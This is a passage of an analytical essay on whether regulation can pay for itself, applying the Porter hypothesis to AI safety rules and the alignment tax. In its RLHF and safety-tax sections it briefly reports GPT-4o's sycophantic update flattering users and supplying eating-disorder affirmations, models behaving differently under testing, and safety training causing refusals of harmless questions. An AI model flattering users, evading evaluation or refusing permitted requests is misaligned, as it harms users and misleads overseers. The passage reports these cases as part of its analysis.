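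Dow's $2.4 million saving is compatible with its net loss because the saving came from a single project, while the loss covers the company's whole environmental budget. The economist David Popp has suggested that such cases should be common because the returns to research are very uneven. For example, a firm might spend $1 million on each of ten compliance projects, recovering $300,000 from each of the first nine and $5 million from the tenth. The tenth would make an excellent case study, but the firm would have spent $10 million to get back $7.7 million.

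An earlier article, Resources for the Future's *Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy*, had questioned whether the missed profits were mistakes. Searching costs money, so a sensible firm stops when it expects the next search to cost more than it will yield. The firm will therefore miss some profitable changes, and an observer who already knows about them will think it foolish. To show that firms search too little, one would have to count the failed searches as well as the successful ones. And if managers can't spot a profitable process in their own factory, a government official seems unlikely to spot it either.

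The last point is weaker than the others, because on Porter's account the official only has to forbid the pollution, and the firm's own engineers do the looking. The point about stopping is much harder to answer, and it applies directly to AI developers, which may have ignored some safety technique out of carelessness or because they reasonably guessed that it wouldn't be profitable.

Shaw and Stroup, in *Do Environmental Regulations Increase Economic Efficiency?*, compared Porter's claim to an old theory about trade unions. Textbooks once taught that when a union forced wages up, the shock would make managers run the business better, and the gains would pay for the increase. Later studies in the United States and Britain found that unionised firms had higher wages but lower profits. The comparison is suggestive, but a pollution rule, unlike a wage rise, directs managers' attention to a particular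 kind of waste.

Porter and van der Linde distrusted the cost figures because companies know the price of a filter but may never count an improvement in yield in their environmental budgets. Industry forecasts had also been much too high. Paper mills had predicted that one set of rules would cost $16.40 per ton, and the actual figure was between $4.00 and $5.50. The rules still cost the mills money, though, so the lower figure doesn't show that they were profitable. Porter and van der Linde claimed that innovation "may partially or more than fully offset" the cost, and most of this evidence supports only a partial offset.

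### Why a firm might leave money on the ground

Some later theorists looked inside the firm to explain how a rule could raise profits. A new process costs money this year and saves it in later years, so a manager who puts things off keeps postponing it even when it would be profitable. A rule with a deadline ends the postponement. *A Theoretical Foundation of the Porter Hypothesis* (Ambec and Barla, 2001) models a manager who knows the true cost of a cleaner process and an owner who doesn't. The manager can exaggerate the cost and keep part of the difference. An environmental rule reduces what the manager gains from exaggerating. If that reduction is worth more to the owner than the cost of compliance, the rule makes the firm more profitable.

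In other replies, firms still maximise profit, and the problem is a market failure. Research often benefits rivals, who can copy the result. Suppose two firms could each spend $10 million developing a cleaner process. Each firm's work saves it $7 million and saves its rival another $5 million. A firm that acts alone loses $3 million. If its rival is already spending, it gains $5 million by copying but only $2 million by spending too. Because each firm maximises its own profit, neither spends anything. A rule that makes both do the work leaves each $2 million better off.

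In its argument about alignment windfalls, Elicit had the opposite worry, that a firm would find a profitable safety technique and keep it secret. Where secrets are hard to keep, the danger is that nobody will pay for the research. A rule is one remedy, but Resources for the Future noted that governments can also subsidise the research. It added that knowledge that leaks to domestic rivals will usually leak to foreign ones too, so the country that pays shouldn't count on an advantage.

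Firms may also fail to coordinate because buyers can't judge quality, the same problem that keeps AI customers from paying much extra for safety. Fierce competition then leaves only dirty products on sale, unless a trustworthy label identifies the clean ones. In one model Ambec and colleagues review, customers respond to the whole industry's record rather than each firm's. A firm therefore gains little by cleaning up alone, but all firms can charge more if they all clean up. AI developers are plausibly in that position, since a frightening accident at one would make customers warier of the others.

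Some rules raise profits without any innovation. A limit on emissions can push up prices by reducing output, and free permits for existing polluters make entry relatively more expensive for newcomers. Shaw and Stroup give the example of Weyerhaeuser, a timber company that cuts mainly on its own land. Its chairman enthusiastically supported restrictions on logging in public forests, which drove up the price of timber. Similarly, a large AI developer might welcome a costly safety rule because it has found an innovation offset, or because its smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

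These models show that a rule can make a profit-seeking firm richer, which the simple inequality seemed to exclude, but they don't show how often this happens. Economists have tried to find out by running statistical tests on regulated firms.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

People disagreed about the Porter hypothesis partly because they were arguing about different claims. Jaffe and Palmer distinguished three, now known as the weak, narrow and strong versions. Each has a natural counterpart in AI.

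| Version | Claim about environmental rules | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rules cause innovation | A safety requirement leads developers to invent new ways to meet it |
| Narrow | Flexible rules cause more innovation than prescriptive ones | A limit on how often a model misleads users produces more invention than an order to install a particular probe |
| Strong | The innovation more than repays the cost | The requirement leads developers to techniques with a negative alignment tax |

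Few economists would dispute the weak version, because people who face a new constraint look for cheap ways to deal with it. But Jaffe and Palmer conclude from it that if firms were already maximising profit, the inequality holds, and whatever they invent to meet the rule must cost them more than it returns. Firms that already own clean technology or are unusually good at complying can still profit, because the rule hurts their rivals more. A developer with a good monitoring system could likewise profit from a law that made everyone else build one.

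The strong version drops the assumption that firms find every profitable opportunity by themselves. AE Studio's plan can work only if this version is at least partly true, because the plan relies on profitable techniques that developers have so far missed.

The practical difference appears when enforcement stops. Suppose a law requires a monitoring system that costs a developer $10 million a year and brings in $3 million, and the developer's engineers then cut the cost to $5 million. In this favorable case for the weak version, the expected penalty needed to keep the system running falls from $7 million to $2 million. But the regulator can never stop enforcing the law, because the developer would still save $2 million a year by switching the system off.

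Now suppose the engineers also find that the system catches faults customers care about, and its value rises to $6 million, $1 million more than it costs. The developer then has no financial reason to remove it if the law is repealed, and competitors in countries that never had the law have a reason to copy it. If the strong version holds for a technique, that technique should spread, provided that rivals hear of it, can reproduce it, and don't have a much better use for the same engineers. The last condition resembles an objection from critics who thought green investment would crowd out better projects. Porter and van der Linde replied that firms had barely explored this kind of innovation, so good opportunities probably remained, and that it took up only a small part of investment in most industries.

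A strict rule can also discourage the innovation it is supposed to produce. A firm may decide not to look for a cheap way to cut pollution if it fears that the regulator would respond by tightening the standard. An AI developer that proved it could detect deception cheaply would run the same risk, which is one more reason to make standards predictable, as Porter and van der Linde insist.

### Searching without being made to

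Porter's mechanism starts with a rule that firms must obey. Dow's engineers redesigned their process because the old one had become illegal. A company that sells interpretability has to find the profit without a comparable rule to make its customers look for it. If the strong version of the hypothesis turned out to be true of environmental rules, it would show that firms can overlook profitable ways to reduce a harm. It would also suggest that firms don't find them when left alone, because the case for the rule is that they had failed to look.

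Voluntary programmes, such as Green Lights, can also start a search. In the working-paper version of their review, Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011) describe Enviroclub, a Canadian programme that brought small and medium-sized firms together in groups of 10 to 15. Each firm attended four days of workshops, received 90 hours of a consultant's time and promised to adopt at least one of the consultant's recommendations. The first 187 projects were all profitable.

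Enviroclub's success rate was 100% mostly because the firms volunteered and the consultants looked for profitable projects. The managers they advised may also have lacked the time or expertise to find such projects themselves. Interpretability researchers have a harder job, because they are still working out what their tools can do. But Enviroclub suggests that outsiders can do part of the search. An interpretability company might do this for an AI developer, but it would have to persuade the developer to pay for its time.

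How much profit strict rules are likely to uncover depends on whether AI developers are more like the firms Porter described or the ones his critics described. Resources for the Future argued that managers neglect savings mainly when competition is weak. Leading AI developers compete fiercely, so on that view they have probably already taken the obvious profits from interpretability. But Porter and van der Linde were writing about companies that had little experience with environmental problems and had focused on other things. The AI industry is in a similar position with safety, having spent most of its effort on making models more capable.

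A rule also determines where a firm searches. Dow looked at its evaporation ponds because the law regulated them, and by luck or skill it found savings there. A company that searches for profit will start with whatever customers complain about, and will find the more serious dangers only if they happen to be related to those complaints. If Dow's engineers had found no cheaper process, Dow would still have had to close the ponds and bear the cost. But an interpretability company that finds nothing customers will buy has no product, and the developers' models are no safer than before.

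## What the data on regulated firms show

Porter's success stories are cases that somebody chose to write about, so they may not be typical. To find out what usually happens, economists have compared thousands of firms under stricter and looser environmental rules. Some of their studies measure innovation, through research spending or patents, and others measure productivity or profit. A rule can lead a firm to file more patents and still reduce its profit.

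### Rules and innovation

Jaffe and Palmer followed 24 American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991. Industries that spent more on complying with environmental rules did less research than the others, but this mostly reflects differences between types of industry, since high-tech industries do more research and spend relatively little on pollution control. When Jaffe and Palmer instead compared each industry with its own past, a 1% rise in compliance spending was soon followed by about 0.15% more research spending. At that rate, an industry whose compliance costs doubled would spend about 11% more on research. The link varied by industry. It was clearly positive in a third of them and clearly negative in fabricated metals.

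The extra research did not lead to a detectable rise in patents. Patents are an awkward measure, though, because the patent office sorts them by technology. If a carmaker invents an electronic controller for fuel injectors, the patent may count toward the electronics industry in the statistics.

Later researchers counted only patents on environmental technology and did find a link. Ambec and colleagues list several such studies, all with positive results. In one, David Popp found that patents on equipment for controlling sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides jumped in the United States, Germany and Japan when each country introduced strict limits. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental rules generally increase green innovation.

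The size of the effect is less certain. Strict rules may cause innovation, but a country with many green inventors may also find it easier to pass strict rules. *Investigating environmental regulation effects on technological innovation*, an analysis of 1,276 estimates from 49 studies, found that ignoring this kind of problem consistently changes the results. Even so, the weak version of the Porter hypothesis is well supported for green innovation.

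More green research need not mean more research overall. Jaffe and Palmer could not tell whether the extra spending came from firms thinking in new ways or was an expensive diversion from other projects. The supply of trained researchers is limited in the short run, so a regulated industry may hire them away from elsewhere. According to Ambec and colleagues, a study of American paper mills found that strict air and water rules shifted investment from raising productivity to controlling pollution. Anthropic's transfer of staff from model development to alignment involves the same trade-off.

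### Flexible and prescriptive rules

Jaffe and Palmer couldn't test the narrow version, because almost all American environmental rules then prescribed both the goal and the way to reach it. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2011) provided better evidence from a survey of more than 4,000 manufacturers in seven industrialised countries. Performance standards limit pollution and let the firm decide how to comply. Managers who said that such standards affected their production were more likely to have a budget for environmental research. Standards that specified a technology had no such effect.

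Pollution taxes leave firms even more freedom, but the survey found no link between taxes and environmental research, probably because such taxes were uncommon and usually low. A Swedish charge on nitrogen oxides, introduced in 1992, worked better. Ambec and colleagues report that a study of 114 combustion plants found large cuts in emissions at little or no cost. They also cite evidence that the stability and flexibility of a policy each encourage innovation, beyond the effect of its strictness.

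A prescriptive rule can slow the spread of better technology. In the 1970s, American air pollution law was stricter for new sources than for existing ones, which left electric utilities with older equipment. An AI law that required expensive tests only for new models could similarly encourage developers to keep selling an old model after they had learned how to make a safer one.

### What the Clean Air Act did to factories

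The strong version predicts that regulated firms become more productive or more profitable. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, tested this with nearly 1.2 million annual observations of American factories from 1972 to 1993. They measured total factor productivity, the output a factory gets from a given quantity of labour, capital and materials. If a factory made 100 tonnes last year and makes 97 this year with the same inputs, its productivity has fallen by 3%. A scrubber that cleans exhaust gas counts as capital but makes nothing the factory can sell, so installing one lowers productivity unless it also leads to savings elsewhere. The measure therefore reflects the cost of compliance minus any innovation offset, but not the value of cleaner air.

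Under the Clean Air Act, every American county either meets or fails a federal standard for each of several pollutants, and its status can change from year to year. In a county that fails the ozone standard, plants in industries that cause a lot of ozone face much stricter rules than other plants there. Suppose a county fails this year, and productivity drops by 4% at its chemical plant and by 1% at its clothing factory. The clothing factory's loss probably reflects the local economy, so the rules account for about 3 percentage points of the chemical plant's drop. Greenstone and colleagues also used plants in other counties to remove changes that affected a whole industry, such as an oil crisis, and compared each plant with itself under strict and lax rules. These comparisons are more reliable because wind can carry pollution for hundreds of miles, so a county could fail because of factories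 in another state, which has little to do with how well its own factories were doing.

Strict rules lowered productivity by 2.6% at the polluting plants that stayed open. Two corrections make the loss larger.

| Estimate | Fall in productivity |
|---|---|
| Surviving plants, with output measured by revenue | 2.6% |
| Corrected for plants that closed | 3.3% |
| Corrected for higher prices | 4.0% |
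| Corrected for both | 4.8% |

The correction for closures is needed because the firms a rule hurts most may close and drop out of the data. Suppose a new rule lowers productivity by 2% at 90 of 100 equally large factories and by 20% at the other 10, which close. A researcher who studies the 90 survivors will report a loss of 2%, but the average for all 100 was 3.8%. The gap between the two figures grows with the losses at the factories that close.

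Nobody can observe how a closed plant would have performed, so Greenstone and colleagues assumed that plants which closed had done worse than the typical plant. If 6% of a group closed, they used the survivors' 44th percentile, rather than the 50th, as the typical result for the whole group. This may overcorrect, because plants also close under lax rules, so the comparison group has lost some of its worst performers too. But an alternative method with stronger assumptions gave corrections about three times as large.

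The correction for prices is needed because most of the data record a factory's revenue, not how many tonnes it made. If strict rules raise costs and the factory charges more, its revenue will hide part of the lost output. Across American manufacturing, a 1% fall in productivity went with a price rise of about 0.35%, so revenue shows only 65% of the real loss:

$$\text{real loss} = \frac{2.6\%}{1 - 0.35} = 4.0\%$$

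Ready-mixed concrete shows this directly, because the census records how many cubic yards each plant makes. In counties with strict rules, productivity measured by revenue fell by only 0.6%, but prices rose by 2.7% and output per unit of input fell by about 3.3%, though the last figure is not statistically significant. Concrete is expensive to transport, so a plant competes mainly with its neighbours, which often face the same rules. That probably made it easier to pass the cost on to customers. A rule shared by competing AI developers could have the same effect. Because price rises can offset lost output, steady revenue would be poor evidence that a safety technique costs nothing.

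With both corrections, the rules cost manufacturers about $21 billion a year in 2010 prices, or 8.8% of their profits. Organic chemical makers lost about 17% of their productivity, while pulp and paper mills gained 2.5%. Rules on carbon monoxide were associated with higher productivity, mainly at oil refineries, but the same refineries lost about as much from rules on sulphur dioxide.

This is strong evidence against the idea that strict rules usually pay for themselves. It is not a fair test of the kind of rule Porter wanted, though, because regulators often required plants to install particular equipment, whatever it cost. The results also count against a simple form of the necessity claim. Strict rules raised a polluting plant's chance of closing in a given year by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average closure rate of 3.7%. The law kept the equipment in place, and competition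 was not fierce enough to close most of these plants, even though they bore a cost that rivals in cleaner counties did not.

### The Los Angeles refineries

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the oil refineries around Los Angeles, which faced some of the strictest air pollution rules in the country. Berman and Bui (1998), in *Environmental Regulation and Productivity*, found that each new local rule cost a refinery about $3 million when it took effect and another $5 million when regulators tightened it. Yet productivity at these refineries rose between 1987 and 1992, while it fell at American refineries as a whole, a gap of 5 percentage points.

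With so few refineries, the gain could easily be chance. The standard error is about 7 points, so the plausible range runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 19. Berman and Bui still thought the gain was probably real. Pollution control took up about 2% of the refineries' output, so if the spending had been pure waste, productivity should have fallen by about 2 points. Managers and engineers also told them that the improvements came from carefully redesigning the process to meet the rules, for example by generating electricity from waste gas. The interviews make this explanation believable, but the figures are also consistent with a 2-point loss.

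Ambec and colleagues state the finding more strongly than the 1999 revision of Berman and Bui's paper does. They write that the refineries had significantly higher productivity than others in the United States. In the 1999 revision, the refineries' productivity *grew* faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and by 1992 their productivity had only recovered to the national average.

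Survivor bias probably doesn't explain this. In a companion study, *Environmental Regulation and Labor Demand*, Berman and Bui found no evidence that the Los Angeles rules made plants close.

Berman and Bui suggest that refineries in Texas had good reasons to wait before buying the new equipment, even if it was profitable. The equipment was expensive, nobody knew how well it would work, and future rules were uncertain. A refinery that waited could learn from refineries in Los Angeles without paying for a trial itself. Without rules, even profitable AI safety techniques may spread slowly, because every developer may prefer to let a rival try them first. Published trials would help, as Elicit argued about alignment windfalls.

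### How long the gains take

The survey by Lanoie and colleagues covers each step of Porter's argument, from rules to research to profit. Strict rules made firms more likely to have an environmental research budget, and this research went with better business results. But strict rules also hurt business results directly, by more than twice as much as the research helped, so innovation offset only part of the harm. The survey relied on managers' opinions of how strict their rules were and how well their business was doing, and a manager whose factory is losing money may be quicker to call the rules strict.

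It also covered only a few years, and Porter and van der Linde had conceded that innovation might not cover its cost in the short term. Ambec and colleagues describe a study by Lanoie and others of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec that allowed for a delay. Stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year and raised it slightly in the second. Larger gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the initial loss. The effect was stronger in industries that faced more outside competition, whereas the necessity claim would suggest the opposite.

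In the American data, by contrast, Greenstone and colleagues found a loss among plants at least three years old. It was 1.7% from the current year's rules alone, and 3.1% once they included the previous two years' rules. They did not look further back, so a recovery in the third or fourth year remains possible. The Quebec study used averages for whole sectors, which can rise because the least productive factories have closed. The American study deserves more weight because it is much larger and follows individual plants, but neither study establishes what happens after four years.

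More recent evidence from Europe suggests that the result depends on the firm. In *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, Benatti, Groiss and colleagues (2024) examined how productivity changed after governments tightened environmental policy. Productivity suffered more at heavy polluters than at cleaner firms, but large heavy polluters became more productive, which Benatti and colleagues attribute to easier access to finance and a greater capacity to innovate. They conclude that the Porter hypothesis does not hold in general, but that stricter policy can raise productivity when firms have the resources or when the policy supports new technology.

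The leading AI developers resemble the firms that gained, because they have plenty of money and researchers. A small developer may not have these resources, so a strict safety rule could be profitable for the largest companies and costly for everyone else.

### What two thousand estimates add up to

Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of firms, plants or industries.

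Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version, in which strict but flexible rules make a country more competitive over time. It is also consistent with rules having small costs that most studies were unable to detect. If the true loss is 2% and a study can reliably detect only losses above 5%, it will usually find no statistically significant effect.

The results for countries are also hard to interpret, because a country's average productivity can rise without any firm becoming better off. Suppose a country has one factory that makes 100 units per worker and another, equally large, that makes 60. The average is 80. If a strict rule closes the second factory, the average rises to 100, although the first factory has not changed. Ambec and colleagues mention a theoretical model in which an emissions tax makes firms retire their older machines, and average productivity rises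 while profits fall.

A factory may also move to a country with weaker rules, which removes it from the national average just as closing would. According to the reviews that Ambec and colleagues cite, strict rules drive some polluting industry abroad, but the effect is too small to be the main influence on trade or investment. Wages, transport and access to customers usually matter more.

Publication bias might also distort the count, since researchers and journals tend to prefer clear results, but it isn't obvious in which direction. A study that found regulation paid for itself would be surprising and easy to publicise, but many economists would have been more ready to believe one that found a cost. So many insignificant estimates have been published that the bias can't have been overwhelming.

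Together, the studies support the weak version for green technology and give the narrow version some support. The strong version seems to hold for some firms and rules, but not in general. When researchers can measure the net effect on firms precisely, they more often find a modest cost than a gain.

### How this record enters the AI debate

Writers on AI policy have used this research to argue that safety rules need not slow developers down. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls environmental regulation perhaps the strongest evidence against the idea that countries must sacrifice safety oversight to win an AI race. Abiri says a meta-analysis of 58 international studies confirms that environmental rules consistently drive innovation.

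In the footnote for that claim, Abiri cites Cohen and Tubb, who analysed 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness and most often found no significant effect. The number 58 matches the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which supports a positive effect, but on green innovation. Abiri also writes in the footnote that strict but flexible regulation typically raises productivity, which goes well beyond what Cohen and Tubb found. Abiri treats the Porter hypothesis as evidence of regulation's benefits, but it is the claim that all these studies tested.

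If AI safety rules work as environmental rules have, developers will probably invent better safety techniques. That is a good reason to have the rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the developers' products will be better or cheaper than those of unregulated rivals.

Some of Abiri's other examples have similar problems. One is Tesla, which Abiri credits to California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles. Tesla was a new company that specialised in electric cars, so its success shows that a rule can create an opportunity for newcomers, but not that it made the existing carmakers richer. Another is the British "regulatory sandbox", in which financial start-ups test products under a regulator's supervision. Companies that passed their tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they were probably better than average to begin with, so this is partly a selection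 effect. A second study Abiri cites found a more believable 15% increase in funding.

Another argument in the same article doesn't depend on Porter. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly anyway, a country gives up little lasting advantage by accepting rules that slow its developers slightly. This argument holds even if every safety rule has a net cost, and it fits the environmental evidence better, which mostly points to real but bearable costs.

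For a single company, though, a delay is more dangerous when the gaps between competitors are narrow. Abiri notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by about six months, long enough to lose a lead of a few months. Later Chinese models got through the process within weeks, once developers and regulators had standardised the paperwork, although compliance still did not become profitable.

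### What carries over to AI

The Quebec firms needed two years to see any gain and three or four to see a large one, but AI developers release new models every few months. In the earlier example, a careful developer loses 5% of its sales relative to its rival with each release. If it releases two models a year, its market share will have fallen from 50% to about 42% after three years, when the larger gains would just be starting. A rule that applied to both developers would avoid this by making the rival pay the same cost while both learn.

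But the delay may be shorter in AI. Factories replace expensive equipment slowly, and permits for an expansion can take long to negotiate. A developer can change its training data or add a probe without rebuilding anything, and much of what its engineers learn will be useful for the next model. The Quebec figures are therefore a reason to expect some delay, but a poor guide to its length.

AI companies may also find it easier to move than factories do. A cement plant has to be near its customers, while a developer can serve a model over the internet from almost anywhere. So the small effect of environmental rules on where factories go is only weak reassurance about AI. A developer can escape a law that applies where it trains a model by moving its computers, but it can escape a law that applies where it sells the model only by giving up the customers there.

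There are also far too few leading developers to repeat the study by Greenstone and colleagues, which covered about 189,000 plants and thousands of changes in the rules from county to county. With five or six developers, one lucky research project or serious accident could outweigh the effect of any rule, and there would be no large group of similar companies without the rule to compare them with.

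The most important difference is what regulators can measure. Instruments can record how much ozone is in the air over a county, and the Clean Air Act study depends entirely on such readings. The readings determined which plants faced strict rules, and they showed that the rules had worked, because pollution fell faster in the counties with strict rules than elsewhere. Regulators have no comparable measure of an AI model's danger. Tests before release cover a small sample of situations, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

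This makes flexible rules hard to apply where they would be most useful. A regulator can set and check a limit for some AI faults, such as how often a model invents citations. For the more serious dangers, it will often have to require something it can see, such as a monitoring system, tests or a written report. Developers will then look for cheaper ways to produce whatever the regulator checks. A developer could comply in full and halve the cost of its safety reports without making its model any safer.

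## Safety methods that made AI models more useful

Every leading AI developer uses some form of RLHF, though no law required it. Its adoption is therefore the best evidence for AE Studio's plan to spread safety techniques by making them profitable. RLHF also shows what can happen to a safety technique once it is commercialized.

### What InstructGPT showed

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 often ignored instructions, invented facts or produced toxic text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters, and most of the prompts came from its API customers.

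The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should only use information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

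All this took little computing power. Training the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% as much as training GPT-3. (Leike's higher estimate of the cost also counted staff and human raters.)

However, InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues then mixed ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage. This reduced the declines on every test and raised the model above GPT-3 on one, but it still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

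The safety training made the model slightly worse on some public tests but much better at the work OpenAI's customers were paying for, so they had little reason to mind. Public tests tend to use tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and answering questions, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax. RLHF spread because it was cheap and greatly improved the product. Writing for AE Studio, Rosenblatt (2025) argues in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that the major developers use RLHF because competition requires it. It also spread beyond the United States. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave its R1 model a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

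### Which part of RLHF sold

OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first when training InstructGPT, even when a request might be harmful, but for the final evaluation it told the contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". The commercial success therefore came from a model that OpenAI had trained mainly to follow users' instructions.

When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

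Critics of AE Studio have argued that a method like this can serve either usefulness or safety. An AI agent made to think through the consequences of an action before taking it could check whether the action will work and what it will cost, which would make the agent a better product. It could also check whether the action is ethical, but that takes slightly longer, so the ethical check has a small positive tax even though the method as a whole is profitable. The critics expected the same of RLHF, and saw no reason why a model would become less capable if its developer told raters to reward only helpfulness.

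AE Studio accepted that some methods work this way but put RLHF in a different group, whose methods make a model safer partly by making it more capable. It pointed out that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between a base model and a finished assistant, a difference that goes far beyond refusing rude requests.

Both sides are right, but they are making different comparisons. RLHF makes a model more useful than it would be without RLHF, so by that comparison its tax is negative. But now that everyone uses RLHF, a developer chooses between rewarding both helpfulness and harmlessness and rewarding helpfulness alone. InstructGPT was trained mostly for helpfulness and sold well, which supports the critics.

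### When users' approval became a target

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI already trained the model by rewarding answers for qualities such as being correct, helpful and safe. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI's early explanation, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

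OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process. It relied on the users' approval and finished the rollout on 25 April. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, and it has since called the release the wrong decision. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception, even when user tests look good.

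The quick withdrawal is some evidence that bad behaviour is bad for business, but this flattery was heavy enough for people to notice and complain about. Milder flattery might have passed the same user tests and stayed. OpenAI also kept using RLHF, a profitable method, throughout and changed only what it rewarded, so RLHF's popularity is weak evidence of how much safety it provides.

### What safety training costs now

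Reasoning models have made the alignment tax easier to see, because a little damage to a long chain of reasoning can spoil the answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. The responses were short, fixed refusals in one version and included long chains of reasoning in the other. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often the model gave harmful answers to harmful questions.

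| Stage of training | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on long, reasoned responses | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model very safe but lowered its accuracy by 31 percentage points, more than it had gained from learning to reason. Training on the longer responses lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. On another model, the longer responses lowered accuracy on a science test by 8 points without making that model any safer. The training cost almost nothing, since each run on the first model took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors.

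These figures come from a deliberately simple procedure that mixed no reasoning problems into the safety training. More careful methods do much better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods then available reduced the tax but left a slight loss. By late 2026 Sun and colleagues had brought it close to zero. Their method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 65.8 to 94.3 and its general score from 73.4 to 73.8. If the tax can be negative, as in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), this is a tax of about −0.5. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points, and the 671-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 on a test of general knowledge. Differences this small could easily be noise.

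But mathematics and coding tests don't measure everything customers care about. The 7-billion-parameter model went from refusing 5% to 22% of harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. These questions are unusually tricky, so everyday users would see fewer refusals, but each refusal still leaves a paying customer without an answer.

Safety training can also make a model's answers worse even when it doesn't refuse. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with copies whose refusal behaviour had been removed. Another AI model judged which version answered sensitive-looking but harmless questions more helpfully. In two of the three sets of questions, refusals explained only a small part of the differences between languages. When both versions answered, the judge's preference usually depended on how practical and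 complete the answers were.

Speakers of other languages generally lost more than English speakers, and many also got weaker protection from harmful answers. One model, Qwen3, seemed to have a low tax in some languages only because its safety training barely worked in them. A low tax is therefore good only if the model has become safer.

### The angle between safety and capability

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical account of why the tax varies so much. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, which works like a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving in one direction makes the model safer and moving in another makes it better at a task. Training can shift the model only a limited distance, *B*, because developers penalise large departures from the original. The largest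 safety gain available with a given change in capability is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

Here Δ*S* is the gain in safety, Δ*C* is the change in capability, and *α* is the angle between the two directions. If *B* is 10 and the angle is 60° (cosine 0.5), moving 10 units straight towards safety also raises capability by 5 units. At 120° (cosine −0.5), the same move lowers capability by 5 units.

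| Angle | Train only for safety | Keep capability fixed | Train only for capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | safety +10, capability +5 | safety +8.7 | safety +5, capability +10 |
| 90° | safety +10, capability 0 | safety +10 | safety 0, capability +10 |
| 120° | safety +10, capability −5 | safety +8.7 | safety −5, capability +10 |

The first row shows the situation AE Studio hopes for, in which safety training also makes the model more capable. But a developer that cares only about capability will stop at +5 on safety, half of what is possible, because getting the rest would lose it 5 units of capability. A technique can therefore have a negative tax compared with doing nothing and still reduce capability too much for a developer to use it in full.

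Young's "tax rate" for a single capability is the square of the cosine. It is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, because squaring removes the minus sign, so the rate cannot show whether safety training raises or lowers capability. Under the formula, safety and capability rise together at a small angle, and safety training reduces capability only when the angle is more than 90°, yet Young describes a very small angle as the case in which safety must reduce capability. The tax rate does give the middle column, the safety available without changing capability, which is 10 × √(1 − 0.25) = 8.7. Sun and colleagues do essentially this for the 120° case when they subtract the part of a safety update that opposes reasoning.

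Some of the overlap between safety and capability may be accidental. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts share space, and a larger model has more room to separate them. Young predicts that this part of the tax will shrink as models grow for tasks such as arithmetic and translation. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves and would remain however large the model became. Writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require understanding what the reader believes, and knowledge of chemistry is useful for making both medicines and poisons.

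This theory has no experiments of its own. It fits several earlier findings, but Young doesn't count them as evidence, because many other theories would fit them too. It covers small changes and average behaviour, not determined attackers. It also takes the safety direction as given, so if a developer had measured safety by users' approval, the GPT-4o update might have counted as progress.

### AE Studio's ten examples

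Rosenblatt lists ten recent papers as evidence that alignment techniques can improve performance. The papers do describe better performance, but several don't describe a reduction in danger, or at least not directly.

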